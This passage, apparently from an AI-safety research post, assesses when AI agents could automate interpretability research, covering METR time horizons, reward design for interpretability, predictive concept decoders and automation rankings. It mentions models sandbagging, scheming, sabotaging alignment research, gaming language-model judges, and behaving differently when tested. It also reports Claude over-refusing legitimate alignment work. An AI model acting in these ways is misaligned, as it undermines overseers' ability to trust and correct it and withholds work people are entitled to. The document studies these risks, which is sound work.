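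Lucas Teixeira replied that companies control the computing power. If automated research takes off, he expects them to use more of that power for their own projects than they sell to the public, so outsiders couldn't compete. He added that finishing alignment research sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives sooner still. Johnswentworth doubted both that every company would keep its models to itself and that a shortage of computing power would hold back safety research.

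Thane Ruthenis could imagine companies withdrawing their best models from the public, for example because the models had become too useful for cyberwarfare. Companies might also sell only to large, vetted customers. A 90-day lead could then matter a lot, because progress in that time might equal the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the illustration, an outside group that gets agents three months late completes 9.75 research-years by the three-year deadline, while a company with a full year of access completes 12. The outside group's chance of maturity is 0.5 instead of 0.8, even if its agents are just as fast.

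If Heimersheim is right that interpretability depends less on hardware, outsiders would lose less in interpretability than in other fields. But the agents run on chips, so automated research needs computing power even when its experiments need very little.

Jurkovic also advises delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little time compared with other work. One safety researcher compares this to space travel, where a probe launched later with better engines can overtake one launched earlier. The researcher suggests that teams assume coding time halves every year and, before starting a large project, explain why it has to happen now and not in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. The researcher judged that half of their own papers from 2024 had been badly timed, although working on them had been good training.

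For the bottom-up programme, this is a reason to postpone large training runs of SAEs or transcoders and spend the time working out what an explanation should be. Africa's forecast supports the same choice, because in it agents take over well-specified work first. But a team can't completely separate defining explanations from engineering, because researchers often discover that a definition is bad only after building something with it. Jurkovic also notes that impressive engineering can help win the credibility he recommends.

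The delay argument also applies to cheap methods. A study of how well a probe works on today's model may be out of date in two years, when agents could repeat it on a newer model in far less time. The exceptions are projects whose results people need sooner, including work on any probes and monitors that companies will use to watch the first research agents.

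## How much interpretability research can AI systems do now?

In the illustration, much depends on whether capable research agents arrive twelve months before the deadline or only three. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 essay, tries to estimate when AI could do open-ended interpretability research, which includes developing new paradigms as well as applying existing methods.

The answer relies on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. The essay's author expects AI to need a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours to produce new paradigms. If horizons double every 100 to 250 days, AI would reach that level between 2027 and 2030. The author gives this range of dates a 66% probability.

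### Turning interpretability into a score

This forecast assumes that developers can train an AI to get better at interpretability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, needs a reward that a computer can calculate, but nobody has a direct way to score how well someone understands a network.

The author instead proposes a set of questions about a model's behaviour. They should be slow to answer by running the model, quicker to answer for anyone who understands how it works internally, and easy to mark. One question is how well the model could do on a task with the best possible prompt. Another is which of several new training examples would improve it most.

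One agent develops an interpretability method and runs it on the model without seeing the test questions. This produces a general description of the model, much as training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does. A second agent then answers the questions twice, with the description and without it. The method's reward is the average benefit over $n$ questions:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t(\text{gain in performance},\ \text{computation saved})$$

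The work of producing the description doesn't count against the method, because the description can be reused for every question. An ordinary linear probe would usually score badly, since it answers only the question it was trained for. The author guesses that about 25 tasks would be enough, and they don't need to be related to safety.

These tasks resemble Google DeepMind's proxy tasks, but they reward a method for finding general structure in a network, which is the aim of the bottom-up programme. They also avoid the question of what counts as a good explanation. The author considers using the Alignment Research Center's way of counting bits as the reward instead, but thinks this is less likely to work because it may first need a theoretical breakthrough.

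One commenter saw a possible gap in the design, noting that SAEs "don't use themselves". Training improves only the first agent, but the second has to make use of whatever unfamiliar description it receives.

Requiring answers that are easy to mark also excludes some of the most important safety questions. The author rules out using a language model as the judge, because an agent trained hard against a judge would learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the network. Developers may therefore be unable to reward agents directly for finding situations where a model behaves badly.

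Even if the training succeeds and the resulting methods far outperform human ones, the author is unsure what they would look like.

| Outcome of successful training | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| A complete translation of the network into a form people can read | 5% |
| A general account that leaves some of the model's performance unexplained | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools that offers people no systematic insight | 25% |
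| Better ways of searching a model's behaviour, which beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

Only the first two outcomes, which have a combined probability of 40%, are close to what the bottom-up programme aims for. In the second, the author thinks the account could help people tell whether a model had deliberately underperformed or simply failed. The author is less hopeful that it would help with a model that schemes towards a distant goal, because the training tasks might involve only much shorter stretches of text.

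### Is the forecast on schedule?

METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that its 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours. The number of doublings from there to each end of the forecast's range is

$$\log_2\frac{40}{16} \approx 1.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{1000}{16} \approx 6$$

These take about 5 and 24 months at one doubling every four months, which is roughly the recent pace. The table starts from mid-March 2026 and adds the two doubling times from the essay.

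| Doubling time | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | July 2026 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | August 2026 | March 2028 |
| 250 days | February 2027 | April 2030 |

AI systems may already have passed the lower threshold. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, reaching 1,000 hours would take another 4.6 doublings, which at that rate is about 17 months, in the spring of 2028.

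These dates are less precise than they look. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. It had already enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but few of them were very long (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The November update added longer tasks, which should help.

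Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's horizon had passed 40 hours by the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolates a horizon of 87 hours for the model. It also notes that, according to Anthropic, the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours, though three tasks are far too few to establish that its horizon is that long.

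A 40-hour horizon at a 50% success rate also means that the agent fails about half the time on a week's work, so people can't hand over that work without checking the result. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks the model reliably completes could delegate quite a lot.

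Automating research is harder when nobody can easily check the answer. A METR researcher who helped develop the time-horizon measure writes that some work of this kind is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. Explaining a network is often hard to check, since a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a correct one. The same researcher thinks it is hard to say what a horizon of months would mean, because people working on a project that long collaborate and get feedback from a manager, and METR's tasks included neither.

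### Hours on a benchmark and hours in a laboratory

Real research is messier than METR's tasks, which are mostly well specified and were timed using people with little background knowledge of each one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November report on its own staff's work, estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Agents therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person about three hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

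If the 40 to 1,000 hours in the forecast are hours of real research, agents starting from a three-hour horizon in October 2026 need 3.7 doublings to reach the lower figure and 8.4 to reach the higher one. If their horizon doubles every four months, they will reach these figures in early 2028 and the summer of 2029. Both dates fall within the forecast's 2027–2030 range, so the forecast holds even after this quite severe correction.

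OpenAI's figures give some support to the assumption that real-world time horizons will keep growing at nearly the benchmark pace. In March, its agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so their horizon at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

Naam draws a gloomier conclusion about their progress from the time horizon at an 80% success rate. He estimates that this horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview's horizon at the same success rate was about four hours. The 80% horizon is the better guide for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but a researcher who can easily check results and discard failures can use a much less reliable agent.

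### What happens when agents try research

AI systems' clearest successes in interpretability research so far are on narrow tasks. In Patel, Zhang and Hu's work, a language model grouped the features in attribution graphs about as well as people did, but people had already chosen the method, trained the transcoders and decided what counted as a good grouping. An agent that made those choices itself would be doing much more of the research.

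Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that doing the engineering well isn't enough to produce research that experts accept.

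OpenAI's figures follow a similar pattern. Its agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but at launching them only 35% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents still struggle to plan experiments and judge research, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people need a long time to correct. For interpretability, this would shift some of the labour from running experiments to checking them.

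A clear score helps AI systems do research, though perhaps less than the 2025 forecast requires. METR tested six models on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each run had a budget of up to $10,000. The agents started from a program that volunteers had already made much faster. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

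METR estimated that human contributors had needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each one-percent improvement. On that estimate, the agents were better value than people only for budgets of up to $3,300, and some models weren't better value at any budget. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. Anyone can measure success by timing the program, so unclear feedback can't explain the modest results. But the easy improvements had already been made when the agents started, which is less true of a young field like interpretability. Newer models might also do better.

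METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The failure on evaluations is particularly relevant because designing an evaluation and designing a proxy task for interpretability both require deciding what to measure and working out how a system could do well for the wrong reasons. The training scheme in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* needs about 25 good tasks before agents can improve by practising on them, and for now people will probably have to write those tasks.

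Even at Anthropic, where METR thinks AI has sped up research considerably, METR heard during a visit that the models mostly assist people, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also heard of signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. In informal polls, some staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

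Anthropic is also investigating automated alignment researchers, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether models sabotage alignment research, according to *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* A more mundane obstacle is that Claude refuses too many legitimate requests for help with alignment research, according to Africa, who cites the institute's experience. Developers can presumably fix this more easily than they can teach a model good judgement.

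### Training a model to explain another model

Agents could do interpretability differently from people. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposes training an AI assistant solely to understand a particular model. Developers would train it on a task, such as predicting the effect of changing an activation, that it could do well only by learning something about the model's internal structure. They would use a very large amount of data and design the assistant so that people could access what it had learned.

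His example is the **predictive concept decoder**. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder predicts what the model does using only this list. Developers train the pair on a large number of activations and outputs from ordinary web text, then fine-tune it to answer users' questions about the model.

The short list is a bottleneck between the two parts that lets a person look at the concepts behind an answer. Without it, the assistant could pass along the activations in a form that only it could interpret. An SAE's features are also sparse, but they are trained to reconstruct the activations, whereas these concepts have to be useful for predicting behaviour. This partly answers Google DeepMind's complaint that nobody knew what a good reconstruction score meant. Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, not because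 they solve superposition.

Natural language autoencoders, another approach from 2026, turn activations into a written description and then try to recover the activations from it. The description is easier to read than a list of features, but a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains the right information, not that each sentence is true as a human reader would understand it.

### When a fluent explanation is wrong

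Anyone can check a decoder's prediction against what the model actually did. It is harder to check the reason the decoder gives for it.

The bottleneck limits the information the decoder receives, but the decoder can still fill the gaps with facts it learned in training. For the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the encoder's list might contain only "Dallas" and "capital". The decoder could still predict "Austin" and output an explanation in which the model used Texas as an intermediate step. That explanation would be correct for Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the swap to California showed. It would be false for a model that had simply memorised the answer, even though the prediction would be just as accurate.

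Training on interventions would help with this. If researchers remove the Texas features and the model still answers "Austin", an assistant that has learned the real mechanism should predict this result, but one guessing from general knowledge may not. Steinhardt also suggests asking assistants for claims that people can test, and rewarding the assistants according to how well people do with their help. The second idea is risky if another language model stands in for the person, as he proposes, because the assistant may learn to satisfy that model. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* rules out language-model judges for the same reason.

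Questions about deception remain the most difficult. An assistant can train on millions of predictions about web text, but nobody has confirmed examples of strategic deception to include among them. Its answer to "is this model scheming?" would therefore depend on how well it generalised from easier questions. Probes have the same problem. An assistant could plausibly generalise better than a probe, because it has learned about the whole model rather than one labelled property. But its mistakes may be harder to notice, because it can give a persuasive explanation while a probe gives only a number.

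### A cheap method or cheaper reverse-engineering?

Steinhardt thinks his approach combines the ambitious and pragmatic sides of the interpretability debate. He calls the assistant ambitious because its training pushes it towards a complete understanding of the model. He calls its answers pragmatic because people can use them and often test them. He finds current ambitious interpretability "very indirect and potentially impossible", and thinks pragmatic researchers give too little attention to how networks combine simple parts into complicated ones.

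The timeline argument depends on when the first trustworthy answer arrives and how much each later one costs. Once trained, an assistant works as a cheap method because it answers a question without giving a full account of the network. Training is a large upfront cost, and a new frontier model would probably need a new assistant, just as it needs new transcoders. But developers already know how to train large models on prediction tasks, and they can buy more computing power and data for this much more easily than they can develop a theory of what a feature is.

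It is less clear that an assistant reduces the work needed for bottom-up understanding. If the assistant understands the model but no person does, that understanding is in another network nobody can read. The bottleneck lets people see the concepts but not how the model combines them. Steinhardt suggests replacing the list with something more structured, such as logical formulas, which would be closer to a circuit. If that worked, a method that was already useful at every earlier stage could provide much of the benefit of reverse-engineering.

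Until then, these assistants seem better classed as a new cheap method, though one that takes a lot of resources to set up. One commenter on Steinhardt's post was very excited about using concept bottlenecks to argue that a model is safe, much as people now use the chain of thought. The commenter hoped the bottlenecks might be more reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. That goal is useful even to someone who has given up on complete explanations.

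### Will capabilities research speed up first?

Agents could become good at interpretability too late to help if they become good at building dangerous systems first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, the source of the earlier ratings for interpretability, forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. The conclusion would be roughly the same for any speed-up between two and thirty times. Its ratings average 5.21 for the five safety areas and 6.45 for the five capabilities areas.

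| Research area | Ease of automation |
|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software around an AI agent) | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | 7.09 |
| Data generation | 6.22 |
| Post-training | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5.93 |
| AI control | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work people can't easily judge) | 4.76 |
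| Alignment theory | 4.04 |

Interpretability loses points for its poor feedback, and also because it relies more on insight than most capabilities work, companies have less reason to automate it, and a scheming AI would be more likely to sabotage it. It does well on task length, scoring 7.62. Leaving out the hardware factor, its greatest strength, while keeping the other weights the same lowers interpretability to about 4.6 and raises the capabilities average to about 7.3. Its place in the middle of the table therefore depends on labour being scarcer than chips, which might stop being true once companies run large numbers of agents on those chips.

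*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* gives a rougher ranking, which puts mechanistic interpretability second among the safety fields, just behind scalable oversight. It gives interpretability full marks for feedback because a researcher can often check a method by steering the model and looking at its output. The other forecast gives interpretability a lower mark for feedback. Full marks there would raise its score from 5.53 to about 7.3, moving it from near the bottom of the table to near the top, almost level with agent scaffolding.

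Both may be right about different parts of the field. The full marks are mainly for steering, probes and tuning existing methods. According to the same ranking, agents will probably struggle to develop new methods without human insight, although more computing power might make some of that insight unnecessary, as in natural language autoencoders. The low marks fit bottom-up work much better, since researchers there still disagree about what a complete explanation is.

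If that is correct, agents will speed up cheap methods before they speed up the bottom-up programme. In the earlier calculations for a three-year deadline, cheap work was worth 1 unit, and the programme was worth 0.9 if agents sped up 90% of it in the final year. If the same agents also made cheap work 50% more valuable, they would have to speed up about 96% of the programme's work for it to match the resulting 1.5 units.

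Not everyone expects AI to become able to automate these areas at such different times. One commenter thinks today's models already have the technical knowledge for most fields but lack a general ability to do exploratory research. Once a model has that ability, the commenter expects AI to be able to automate all the fields at about the same time. Another suspects that comprehensive reverse-engineering may be a little easier to automate than the other important parts of alignment, but doesn't think language models can make new advances there yet.

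People can also change which research is automated first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that companies let safety researchers use each new model for a month before applying it to capabilities work. It also recommends that safety researchers write detailed project proposals and turn more of their problems into ones with a measurable score. Africa similarly expects that better ways of checking claims about alignment would do more than anything else to speed up the conceptual work that is hardest for agents. For interpretability, a researcher could begin with the 25 or so tasks that automated training would need, including some held back for testing. These tasks would also allow a fairer comparison of an SAE, a probe and a trained assistant on the same model today.
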